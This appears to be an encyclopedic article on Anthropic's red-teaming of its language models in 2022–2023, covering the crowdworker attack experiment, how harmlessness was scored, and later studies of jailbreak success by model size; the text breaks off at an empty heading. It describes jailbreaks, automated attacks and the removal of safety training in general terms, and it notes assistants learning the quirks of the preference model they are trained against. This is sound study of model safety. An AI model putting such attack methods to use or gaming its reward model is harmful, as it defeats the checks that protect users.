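# Anthropic's red-teaming and early biosecurity evaluations, 2022–2023

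## Background: Anthropic's models and the practice of red teaming in 2022

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find and measure its failures. The AI company Anthropic did this to its own language models in 2022 and 2023. It first paid several hundred crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks through online platforms, not selected for expertise) to provoke the models into harmful answers, and it published the results and transcripts. The following year it had biosecurity experts probe a newer model for dangerous biological knowledge, and it published only an outline of what they found. Those findings fed into the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties Anthropic's safeguards to what its models can do.

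### The company and its models

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021. Tech Brew noted in *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) that few details of its plans were public. Dario Amodei was chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei was president. According to Anthropic (2021), the team had earlier worked on GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, and on training models from human preferences. When Anthropic announced $580 million of new funding in 2022, it had around 40 people in one San Francisco office. The public could not use its models until March 2023, when the company opened its assistant, Claude, to customers beyond a small group of partners (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude*, 2023).

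A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Because the draw is random, the same question can get a harmless answer on one try and a harmful one on the next, so repeating a question improves an attacker's chances of getting a harmful answer.

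*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) described the family of models that Anthropic used in its early research. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts; their count is the usual rough measure of a model's size. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages and internet books, with Python code making up about a tenth. A model could learn some of any technical material in that text, even if nobody intended it to.

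### From a plain model to an assistant

A language model on its own continues text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because many web pages list one question after another. The easiest way to make it act as an assistant is to add a prompt, which is text the model reads before the user's words. Askell and colleagues wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, consisting of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant behaves well. They defined good behaviour as "helpful, honest, and harmless". Harmlessness included politely refusing to help with a dangerous act and, ideally, recognising disguised requests for such help. None of the 14 conversations showed a refusal, yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, apparently by continuing in the character the prompt had set up.

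A long prompt takes up space in the context window and adds computing time, so Askell and colleagues also trained its effect into the model, a step they called context distillation. They trained a model that sees no prompt to give any text the same probability that the prompted model would give it. The training did this by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The researchers did not expect prompting to be enough in the long run. A model that imitates examples of honesty may only appear honest, and may, for instance, falsely imply that it can book a flight.

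Anthropic next trained models on people's choices between replies. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers converse with a model that offered two replies at every turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better reply, while those on the red-teaming task tried to draw out harmful replies and picked the worse one.

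These choices train a preference model, which takes a conversation as input and outputs a single number, or score, for the assistant's reply. In the usual formulation, if replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88 percent. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its predictions best fit the recorded choices. The trained model can then score replies that no person has seen. In Anthropic's red-team research, this number is the harmlessness score, and a lower score means a more harmful reply.

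A preference model can be used for rejection sampling or for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In rejection sampling, the assistant generates several answers, the preference model ranks them, and the user sees only the top-ranked one. In RLHF, the assistant writes a reply, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely. RLHF requires a lot of computation during training but little afterwards, while rejection sampling is easy to set up but requires a lot of computation for every answer.

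RLHF trains the assistant on a preference model's scores rather than directly on human judgments, and Bai and colleagues tested how reliable those scores are. They split their comparison data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and then trained an assistant against one model while using the other as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the independent one, which means the assistant had begun to learn the quirks of the model it was trained against.

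The same researchers found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A preference model trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, which makes sense because the most obliging answer to a harmful request is a harmful one. An assistant trained only to be helpful was far easier to red-team than one trained on both qualities. But crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages, so an assistant trained on both could remain evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question.

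Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, set out to fix the evasiveness and to save on human labels. Their paper came out in December 2022, four months after the crowdworker study, so the models in that study did not use the method. It replaces human judgements about harm with a short list of written principles, on the order of ten, which the researchers admitted to having chosen in a fairly ad hoc way. Training has two stages:

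1. A helpful-only assistant answers prompts that earlier red teamers wrote to provoke harm. The researchers then ask it to criticise its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random and to rewrite the answer accordingly, several times over. A pretrained model then learns from the final versions.
2. The model from the first stage writes pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model picks the better of each pair according to a principle. The researchers mix these machine choices about harm with human choices about helpfulness, train a preference model on the mixture, and run reinforcement learning against it as in RLHF.

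People still supplied the helpfulness labels and, through red teaming, many of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was slightly biased in its favour, because the workers were told to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, and the method was designed to produce harmless replies that weren't evasive.

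### Red teaming before August 2022

The term "red teaming" dates from the United States in the 1960s. In computer security, a red team attacks an organisation's systems at the organisation's request and reports how it got in. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), addressed to senators, describes the AI version as "adversarial testing of AI systems to uncover bad behavior". *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the crowdworker experiment, defines it more broadly, as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them.

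Success is harder to judge when red teaming a language model than when trying to break into a network. It is usually clear whether an intruder got in, but someone has to decide whether a model's reply is harmful, and people disagree. A red-team result therefore depends as much on who judges the replies as on the skill of the attackers.

Companies had a practical reason to attack their own chatbots before the public did. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this kind of attack.

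The largest public collection of human attacks before Anthropic's came from Facebook AI Research. For *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat naturally with a bot while trying to provoke unsafe replies. Each conversation ran to 14 turns. The worker marked each of the bot's replies as safe or unsafe and estimated what share of the population would object to it, and three other people later checked the labels. The resulting Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set, usually described as about 5,000 conversations, contains 5,784 conversations and 78,874 messages. Annotators labelled about 40 percent of the messages offensive; bots wrote a third of those and humans wrote the rest. In more than 42 percent of the conversations, the human sent at least three unsafe messages or probing questions. Xu and colleagues used the data to train a classifier,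 a program that sorts messages into safe and offensive, and used it to filter the chatbot's messages.

Red teaming by people is slow and expensive. In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, automated it in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier flagged the offensive answers. Without any tuning, the attacking model wrote half a million questions, of which 3.7 percent (18,444) drew offensive replies. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for drawing such replies raised the rate above 40 percent, but 78 percent of its questions then contained the same word. The model was repeatedly exploiting one weakness, so the high rate is a poor measure of how many different weaknesses the chatbot had.

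The automated method also depended on the manual one, because Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on the Facebook conversations. It would not count any kind of harm that the classifier could not recognise. About 36 percent of the human-written opening questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3 percent of those from the untuned model and at most 19 percent of those from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and machines find different failures and that testers should use both. They treated a test that drew no harmful replies as evidence of low risk only for questions of the kind tested.

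Both projects looked chiefly for offensive language, though the DeepMind team also found leaked training data and real people's phone numbers. Judging whether a technical answer would help someone do harm takes expertise that recognising an insult does not. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know what expertise their crowdworkers had, and contrasted them with the red team for DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, whose members were specialists in particular fields.

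### What a model will say and what it can say

When an assistant declines a user's request for dangerous information, a reader can't tell from the transcript whether the model never learned the information or learned it and was trained to decline.

An ordinary user of the released product gets what the model *will* say under its harmlessness training and whatever filters and account monitoring the company runs. Someone who removes or evades those safeguards could get what the model *can* say. One way to evade them is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer what it was trained to refuse. Anthropic conceded in *Claude 2* (2023), the announcement of its second main model, that no model is immune to jailbreaks. Someone with a copy of the parameters can go further and retrain the model until it stops refusing.

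The first RSP also distinguishes what a model is capable of from what its safeguards let users do. Anthropic (2023) defined its threshold for dangerous models by "the model's underlying knowledge and abilities", regardless of what the safety features might block, because further training could almost certainly remove RLHF or constitutional training for less than 1 percent of the model's original training cost. For the separate decision to release a dangerous model, Anthropic called for red teaming with the safeguards on, because that decision depends on what harm users could do in practice. It also warned testers that a refusal can hide a capability and produce a false negative.

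*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, uses a similar pair of terms. It separates evaluations of dangerous capabilities from "alignment evaluations", which test whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities for harm. The two pairs are close but not identical, because an inclination is a property of the model, while what users get also depends on filters that the company can quickly add or remove.

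A model's willingness to answer also doesn't prove its ability, since a model with no safeguards may readily produce a page that looks alarming and is wrong. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's post on the biology project, explains that causing harm often takes many accurate pieces of information strung together, and that a single harmful-sounding output is far from enough. The crowdworkers of 2022 mostly tested what models would say, and they judged success by reading the replies. Because the experts of 2023 were testing what a model was able to say, Anthropic gave them an interface without its usual monitoring and they learned to jailbreak the model.

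A successful attack is therefore stronger evidence than a failed one. An attack that draws out an accurate and dangerous answer shows that the model can give it, but when an attack fails, a better attacker might still succeed. Even 150 hours of expert probing can establish only the minimum a model can do, and Anthropic acknowledged in the RSP that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on a generative model's abilities.

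Anthropic's main publications on this work fall within thirteen months, the last four of them within ten weeks.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August 2022 | Ganguli and colleagues publish the crowdworker experiment and its 38,961 transcripts |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude, its first public assistant |
| 11 July 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude 2 |
| 25 July 2023 | Amodei testifies on AI and biological risk before a US Senate subcommittee |
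| 26 July 2023 | Anthropic publishes its outline of the biology project |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic puts the first version of the RSP into effect |

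## How the 2022 crowdworker experiment was run

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks between November 2021 and June 2022. They used the attacks to compare twelve versions of an assistant and to train the safeguards in six of those versions. This double use explains why one version received almost half of the attacks, and why the model that scored the replies had also been used to build some of the systems it scored.

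### The red team

The red team consisted of 324 people in the United States. Of these, 307 came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short paid tasks, and 17 from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Anthropic paid the Mechanical Turk workers $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so a worker had to finish ten conversations in an hour to earn $15 to $19. Upwork workers got at least $20 an hour. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, or about $1.54 per attack. Anthropic estimated that the total cost, including engineering and computing, was at least ten times as much.

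Workers paid by the task earn more if they work faster. Bai and colleagues, who drew on the same pool of workers, found it easier to get high-quality conversations from people paid by the hour, while Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. Some attackers saved time by reusing a template and changing a word or two in each conversation.

Anthropic divided its crowdworkers into two groups. About 30 "select" workers, half from Upwork and half from Mechanical Turk, got regular assignments and had daily contact with the researchers over Slack. The researchers had picked the Mechanical Turk half mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and did not test how well they judged harm. The much larger general group came from Mechanical Turk workers with Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which marks a good record on the platform. Anthropic gave this group mostly red-team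 tasks, on a less regular schedule.

An anonymous survey of the general group received 115 responses. Women made up 52 percent and men 47 percent. About 82 percent were white, 9 percent were Black and one person was Hispanic. Nobody reported being under 25, and 64 percent had at least a college degree. The group's makeup matters because the attackers also decided what counted as harmful.

About 15 percent of the participants, or roughly 50 people, made about 80 percent of the attacks. The results therefore depend heavily on those workers' habits and skill.

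### One attack, turn by turn

Workers had instructions to make the assistant behave badly and say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". Each worker chose a topic and typed an opening message. The assistant offered two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one. That reply became part of the conversation, and the worker wrote the next message. After about four such turns, the worker rated the attack from 0 (unsuccessful) to 4 (very successful) and wrote a short description of what they had tried to do.

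The two-reply screen came from Askell and colleagues, who had built it to compare models and collect human feedback. In red teaming, it gives the attacker an advantage that an ordinary user lacks. If each reply has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, independent of the others, a user who sees one reply per turn has a 34 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply in four turns (1 − 0.9⁴). A worker who sees two per turn has a 57 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁸) and can continue the conversation from the worse reply.

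*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a success rate based on several tries measures something different from a rate based on one, and that researchers often compare the two as if they were the same. All twelve versions in the 2022 experiment showed the worker two replies, so this problem doesn't affect comparisons among them. But the rates can't be read as the share of ordinary conversations that would go wrong.

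Anthropic had workers choose the worse reply so that they could fully exploit a weakness once they had found one. In early versions of the task, Bai and colleagues had noticed that people got confused and made errors when they had to provoke harm but also pick the least harmful reply. Because workers chose the worse reply, conversations grew steadily more harmful, and the training data contained many examples of what a model should not do but very few of a thoughtful answer to someone who keeps pressing a harmful request.

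Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and did not tell them which one they were attacking. Crowdworkers told Anthropic that the models using rejection sampling answered more slowly, and Anthropic raised their pay to compensate. The concealment was probably imperfect, since anyone who noticed the delay could have guessed that they were attacking a different system.

The researchers also let the workers decide what counted as "harmful". They hoped that varied data and the judgment of many people would be about as cost-effective as a smaller, more closely checked set. The guidance was not uniform, though, because at one stage Anthropic sent the select workers a Slack message suggesting, among other things, that they treat confident factual errors as harmful.

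Red-teaming papers often leave harmfulness undefined. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition and 23 gave none. Most of the rest borrowed a definition or relied on an automated judge. The paper distinguishes between whether the model did what the request asked and whether its output could cause harm, but the 0-to-4 rating does not separate the two. A worker who asked for dangerous instructions and got a confident, useless answer could reasonably give it a 4 or a 1. A written definition would have solved only part of the problem. When Wan and colleagues labelled replies themselves, they found that judges can apply a criterion only to claims they can check.

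### Protecting the workers

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed people who had worked on the safety of content moderators at large technology companies. On their advice, the instructions explained what the work was for and what kinds of upsetting material might come up. Anthropic let workers choose their topics and urged them to stay within their own tolerance for risk. It also suggested taking breaks, going for walks and switching to less unpleasant tasks.

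Letting workers choose their own topics protected them, but it also meant that their choices determined what was tested. For example, the models had learned some Python, yet the researchers saw no attacks that asked for harmful code. A topic may be missing from the experiment only because no worker thought of it or wanted to write about it.

In a follow-up task, three reviewers read and rated each of 1,000 finished transcripts, half from attacks on the prompted 52-billion-parameter model and half from attacks on the RLHF model of the same size. The researchers considered this task riskier for workers because reviewers had not chosen the topics and could not steer the conversations. Anthropic restricted it to Upwork workers, paid them by the hour, and let them preview a transcript and skip it. The workers shared a Slack channel with the researchers, where they could ask questions and talk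 to one another.

Anthropic also asked the reviewers how the work made them feel, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The averages were 0.31 for upset, 0.24 each for ashamed, nervous and afraid, and 0.16 for hostile, compared with 1.73 for attentive, 1.33 for active, 1.02 for alert, 0.98 for determined and 0.92 for inspired. Several reviewers wrote that they enjoyed the task.

These figures come from 49 responses by 15 people. The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it by hand over Slack, so answers arrived irregularly. Its questions were about reviewing, and it went only to the small group who were paid hourly and had close contact with the staff. It is therefore little evidence of how the other workers felt, about 300 people on Mechanical Turk who wrote attacks and were paid by the set. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless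 cites the survey as showing that Anthropic's red-teamers felt positively about their red-teaming tasks.

Pendse and colleagues argue that writing attacks carries its own risk, because a red-teamer has to play the person who wants harmful material and help create it, while a content moderator looks at it. They point to interviews and press accounts in which other red-teamers describe guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts. Conditions varied widely across those projects, so the accounts don't show that Anthropic's attackers suffered similarly. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) suggests that support from people in similar roles may be among the most effective protections. Anthropic's reviewers had this kind of support on Slack, but most of its attackers were not in the group.

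### Twelve versions of the assistant

The experiment crossed four types of model with three sizes: 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Model type | How it produces the two replies | Safeguard built with red-team data? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model continues the conversation after a single example that shows it the dialogue format | No |
| Prompted | The same model first reads the 14 sample conversations of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | No |
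| Rejection sampling | The prompted model writes 16 replies, a preference model ranks them, and the worker sees the best two | Yes |
| RLHF | A model trained by reinforcement learning to write replies that score well with a preference model | Yes |

The plain model serves as the control.

Rejection sampling can be a strong filter. If a prompted model gives harmful replies to some message half the time, a worker who sees two replies at random has a 75 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful one. If the worker instead sees the two least harmful of 16 replies, chosen by a perfect ranking, a harmful reply gets through only when at least 15 of the 16 are harmful, which happens about once in 3,900 turns. If the model gives harmful replies 80 percent of the time, the chance is 14 percent with the filter and 96 percent without it. A real preference model makes mistakes, so the actual protection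 is weaker. The filter also does not rank a useful harmless reply above an evasive one, and the researchers had the impression that these models were often harmless because they were evasive.

The prompted model with 52 billion parameters received 17,739 of the attacks, or 46 percent. The other eleven versions received the remaining 21,222, an average of about 1,930 each. Ganguli and colleagues intended this imbalance, which didn't result from random assignment. They needed a large set of attacks to train the preference model for harmlessness. Both rejection sampling and RLHF depended on that model, so much of the data had to be gathered before either safeguard could exist. Bai and colleagues describe the same order of work in their companion project, where the only model available at first was a 52-billion-parameter model with the prompt's effect trained into it. By April 2022 they had 42,000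 red-team comparisons from it, or roughly 10,500 conversations.

The safeguards had thus been trained on attacks by the same pool of workers who later tested them. The tests measured resistance to the sort of attack these workers tended to write, and attackers with different skills or interests could succeed more often.

### From workers' choices to a harmlessness score

Each turn of a conversation yields one comparison. If the worker picked reply A as the more harmful, the preference model is trained to score reply B higher by minimising a penalty, −ln P, where P is the probability, calculated from the two scores, that B is the better reply. If B scores 1 and A scores −1, P is 0.88 and the penalty is 0.13. If the scores are reversed, P is 0.12 and the penalty is 2.13, so training changes the model much more. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest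 available preference, and they gave the rest equal weight.

P depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the penalty unchanged, so zero has no special meaning and a score of −2 does not represent an absolute amount of harm. Every training comparison is between two replies to the same conversation, so the penalty does not directly determine how replies in different conversations should score relative to each other. Yet averaging scores over thousands of different attacks, as the experiment does, requires such comparisons.

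Some evidence suggests that the scores carry over to conversations the preference models were not trained on. Bai and colleagues ran preference models on the first bot message in each of the conversations that Facebook's researchers had collected, and the messages that people had marked as harmful scored significantly lower. This supports comparing average scores over many conversations, but not reading much into a small gap between two individual ones.

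To score an attack, Ganguli and colleagues ran the preference model on each of the assistant's replies, together with everything that had come before it in the conversation. They then had to turn several numbers into one. Take an invented example in which the four replies score 1.2, 0.4, −2.1 and −0.3:

- The mean is (1.2 + 0.4 − 2.1 − 0.3) / 4 = −0.2.
- The minimum is −2.1, the score of the third reply.

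The researchers used the minimum score as a lower bound on how harmless the assistant had been. This suits red teaming because polite replies elsewhere in a conversation do not make a dangerous answer less dangerous. If the worker in the example had continued and drawn two more replies scoring 1.2, the mean would have risen to about 0.27, while the minimum would have stayed at −2.1. The minimum is also biased, because a longer conversation gives it more chances to fall. The researchers found that the choice between mean and minimum did not significantly change their results.

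The larger difficulty is that the researchers used the same preference model to build two of the safeguards and to score them. Rejection sampling shows the replies that the preference model scores highest, so those replies will score well even where it is wrong. RLHF goes further because it trains the assistant to produce replies that the preference model rewards, and the split-data test by Bai and colleagues had already shown that an assistant can learn the quirks of the model it trains against. The researchers noted that they had explicitly trained the RLHF model to maximise harmlessness, so its good scores are partly a check that the training worked.

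Chouldechova and colleagues list the 2022 experiment among studies that use success rates to compare systems. They show how a judge's errors alone can make equally vulnerable systems appear to differ. In their example, half the attacks on each of two systems actually succeed, and the judge correctly classifies 80 percent of replies from each. For the first system, the judge recognizes 90 percent of real successes but also counts 30 percent of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60 percent. For the second, it recognizes 76 percent of successes and miscounts 16 percent of failures, so the measured rate is 46 percent and the system looks safer.

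The preference model's scores in the 2022 experiment may have been more accurate for some models than for others, for at least two reasons. The preference model had helped shape the replies of two of the four model types. Nearly all of its training data also came from models with 52 billion parameters, so the replies of smaller models were less like the data it was trained on. Bai and colleagues described this second problem as a difficulty in training small models, but it applies equally to scoring them.

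The workers' own ratings provide a partial check on the harmlessness scores because they do not depend on the preference model. However, the attackers were grading their own work, and other readers often disagreed with them about which attacks had succeeded. The researchers reported both measures, which were loosely correlated. A finding that appears in both is considerably more reliable than one that appears only in the harmlessness scores.

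### Controlling for skill, intent and platform

Random assignment balances the attackers across models only on average. With a few dozen people making most of the attacks, one version could by chance have met more of the skilled ones. Ganguli and colleagues therefore re-analysed the data with a linear mixed-effects model, a form of regression for data in which the same people appear many times. In outline, it predicts each attack's result as a sum:

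result = average + size + safeguard + (size × safeguard) + intent + platform + worker + error

The size × safeguard term allows a safeguard to work better at one model size than at another. "Platform" records whether the attacker came from Mechanical Turk or Upwork. "Worker" is a random intercept, a separate adjustment for each person for how far their results usually fall above or below the average. If one worker gets unusually harmful replies from every model, the regression attributes this to the worker rather than to the model they attacked most.

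To measure intent, the researchers ran the preference model on the worker's short description of the attack. This is a rough measure, and they acknowledged that it used the preference model outside its training, which had covered an assistant's replies rather than text written by people. They fitted the regression separately to the workers' ratings and the minimum harmlessness scores, and the main comparisons between models held in both.

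The check deals well with the most obvious worry, that a handful of talented attackers produced the differences. But the ratings cluster at 0 and 4, which a linear model describes poorly. Each worker also gets a single adjustment for the whole eight months, so the regression doesn't account for workers getting better with practice. Bai and colleagues thought their crowdworkers had probably improved as the project went on. If the attackers improved too, the later safeguards were tested against stronger attacks than the early prompted model was, and the experiment would understate how much those safeguards helped.

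## What the experiment found about model size and harm

According to the harmlessness score, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The workers' own ratings of the same attacks showed no clear trend with size for any type of model. Ganguli and colleagues reported both results, but their abstract gives only the trend in the score.

### Results on the two measures

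| Comparison | Workers' ratings of success | Minimum harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF models as they grow | No clear trend | Harder to attack |
| Plain, prompted and rejection-sampling models as they grow | No clear trend | Flat |
| Prompted models against plain ones | No discernible difference | Little difference, though the plain model looked less harmful at 52 billion parameters |
| Rejection sampling against the other types | Hardest to attack | Hardest to attack, with RLHF level at 52 billion parameters |

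The workers rated about 35 percent of their attacks as successful. These ratings neither rose nor fell with model size, which surprised the researchers because larger models had usually produced more toxic text in their earlier work.

Rejection sampling did best on both the preference model's scores and the workers' ratings, so its advantage does not rest only on scores from the model that chose its replies. But those replies were often evasive, and the workers rated only how far an attack had succeeded. An assistant that evaded every awkward question would do very well on that rating but be of little use.

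Models prompted with sample conversations did no better than the plain ones, which contradicted an earlier Anthropic result. Askell and colleagues had found that the same prompt reduced toxic output, especially in the largest model. That test used a fixed set of opening texts, which Ganguli and colleagues suggested are less adversarial than a live conversation. A worker can read a reply, see what nearly worked and try again. The interface may also have contributed, since each harmful reply the worker picked became part of the text the model continued, and these replies could gradually outweigh the good examples in the prompt.

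Averages also hide the worst cases. The researchers plotted the full spread of scores for each version, and every version had a tail of very harmful conversations, including rejection sampling and RLHF. In the one example printed for each of those two, the rejection-sampling model answered a harmful question and began to demur only as the conversation got worse, while the RLHF model kept helping for longer, with invented information, before it refused. A model with a better average can still give someone the single dangerous answer they are looking for.

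### Did RLHF models really become harder to attack?

Anthropic had trained the RLHF models against the same preference model that scored them, which casts doubt on the trend with size. If larger assistants are better at learning what the preference model rewards, scores will rise with size whether or not people would find the replies less harmful. Only the workers' ratings could have shown whether people did, and they show no trend. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that this training made good scores likely, but did not discuss what it meant for the trend with size.

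Random assignment and the regression make it unlikely that the largest RLHF model scored well because it happened to meet weaker attackers or milder requests. But if the preference model overrates the replies of RLHF models, it will do so whoever the attacker is, and neither method corrects for that. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this as the difference between reliability and validity. Confidence intervals and significance tests account for chance variation in the sample, but not for systematic error in the measurement.

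The researchers also ran the regression for the harmlessness score with the workers' rating as an extra input. The main results did not change, so the ratings don't explain the trend in the score. The preference model may have picked up real improvements that a five-point rating was too coarse to register, or it may have rewarded features of the replies that no other judge would value. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Scoring the same conversations with a judge trained on other data would be a better test.

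Even if the improvement was real, its cause is unclear because Anthropic trained each assistant, including the 2.7-billion-parameter and 52-billion-parameter ones, with a preference model of the same size. Ganguli and colleagues called this pairing arbitrary. Larger assistants may resist attacks better, or larger preference models may provide better training. Training all three assistants with the same preference model would have distinguished between these explanations.

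### How far people agreed about success

The workers' ratings have weaknesses of their own. Ganguli and colleagues used the follow-up review of 1,000 transcripts to measure how far people agreed about success, with a statistic called Fleiss's kappa. It corrects for the agreement that people would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across the attacker and the three reviewers, kappa was 0.32 on the full scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, counting 3 and 4 as success. Among the three reviewers alone, it was at most 0.55. The researchers called this "poor to fair agreement".

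If each rater calls 35 percent of attacks successful, the share that the attackers reported overall, two raters giving yes-or-no answers at random in those proportions would agree 54.5 percent of the time (0.35² + 0.65²). A kappa of 0.49 then means that two raters agree on about 77 percent of attacks, and 0.55 means about 80 percent. Kappa is lower for the full scale partly because Fleiss's kappa treats the five ratings as unrelated categories, so a 3 and a 4 count as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4.

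Random disagreement on this scale could have hidden a small trend in the ratings, but it could hardly have hidden a large one. Every version of the assistant received at least 1,151 attacks, and ratings between 0 and 4 can have a standard deviation of at most about 2. If the attacks were independent, the standard error of each version's average rating would be at most about 0.06 points.

About 50 workers made about 80 percent of the attacks, so the attacks were not independent. Suppose 50 workers each attacked one version of a model 40 times, and differences between workers accounted for a tenth of the variation in results. The average of those 2,000 attacks would be about as uncertain as the average of 400 independent ones. The regression's adjustment for each worker helps, but it can't supply attacks that those 50 people never thought of. Another 10,000 conversations from the same workers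 would have made the averages more precise but would have been little help in predicting how the models would fare against other people.

### What later studies found about size

Later research supports part of the 2022 result. Larger size alone has not reliably made models resistant to attack. Safety-trained models have often become more resistant as they grow, though several studies found no such trend or the reverse. How developers train and protect their models appears to matter more than size.

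Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, called the 2022 finding a "weak correlation" and noted that three sizes are too few to establish a trend. They tested ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. Most of their tests used classifiers without safety training, and an attack counted as successful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On film reviews, one automated attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model more than 50 times the size of another was easier to fool. This fits the flat trend for the plain models in 2022.

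The same researchers also tested safety-trained Qwen2.5 assistants, which became steadily more resistant with size. They attribute this to larger models learning more from each example in safety training. They had seen this directly in adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks that work against it. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed public data on Pythia classifiers and found that the computation needed to bring attack success below 10 percent grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much.

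The steepest trend within families comes from Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, which tested twelve models on the same 400 harmful requests, first plainly worded and then inside published jailbreaks. The success rates for the jailbreaks were:

| Family | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% (0.5 billion) | 51.2% (7 billion) | 12.6% (72 billion) |
| Llama | 65.6% (1 billion) | 53.8% (3 billion) | 17.4% (70 billion) |

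Two models did not fit the pattern. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave way only 25.4 percent of the time, while Mixtral-8x7B, with 47 billion, did so 41.0 percent of the time. The cause of the gap is also uncertain, because Pal ran the small models locally in compressed form and reached the large ones through hosted services, so the two groups differed in more than size. The automated judge agreed least with a human checker on the models that failed most. But when Pal removed every incoherent reply from the count, the small models other than Phi still averaged about 40 percent and the large ones about 16 percent, so judging error is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

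Other studies found no such trend. Pal notes that the original tests with HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, showed no link between size and resistance within model families from 7 to 70 billion parameters. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) reports a correlation of only +0.11 between size and average attack success. For two attacks written in meaningful language, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, so larger models tended to do worse. The suggested reason is that larger models understand elaborate attacks better and follow them more faithfully. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that size did not predict resistance, and that the ranking of models changed with the measure of success. But it tested only seven models, of 3 to 14 billion parameters, so it could easily have missed a moderate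 trend.

Some results contradict the 2022 trend. *SoK* (2025) compared GPT and DeepSeek models and found that certain automated attacks succeeded more often on larger models, although the GPT models deteriorated less. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested an attack planted in the model's own reasoning and found that the smallest model in each family resisted it best.

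The kind of attack probably explains much of this disagreement. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Between the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, that amount rose about 20-fold for a computation-heavy, optimised attack and about 2.8-fold for a lighter one that reuses ready-made templates. Part of each increase arose because a model with 14 times the parameters takes more computation to run. The larger model gave little protection against the template attack, which was easier to mount. Its success rate within ten tries fell only from 99 percent against the smaller model to 94 percent against the larger, while the optimised attack's rate fell from 99 to 73 percent.

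### Capability and human attackers

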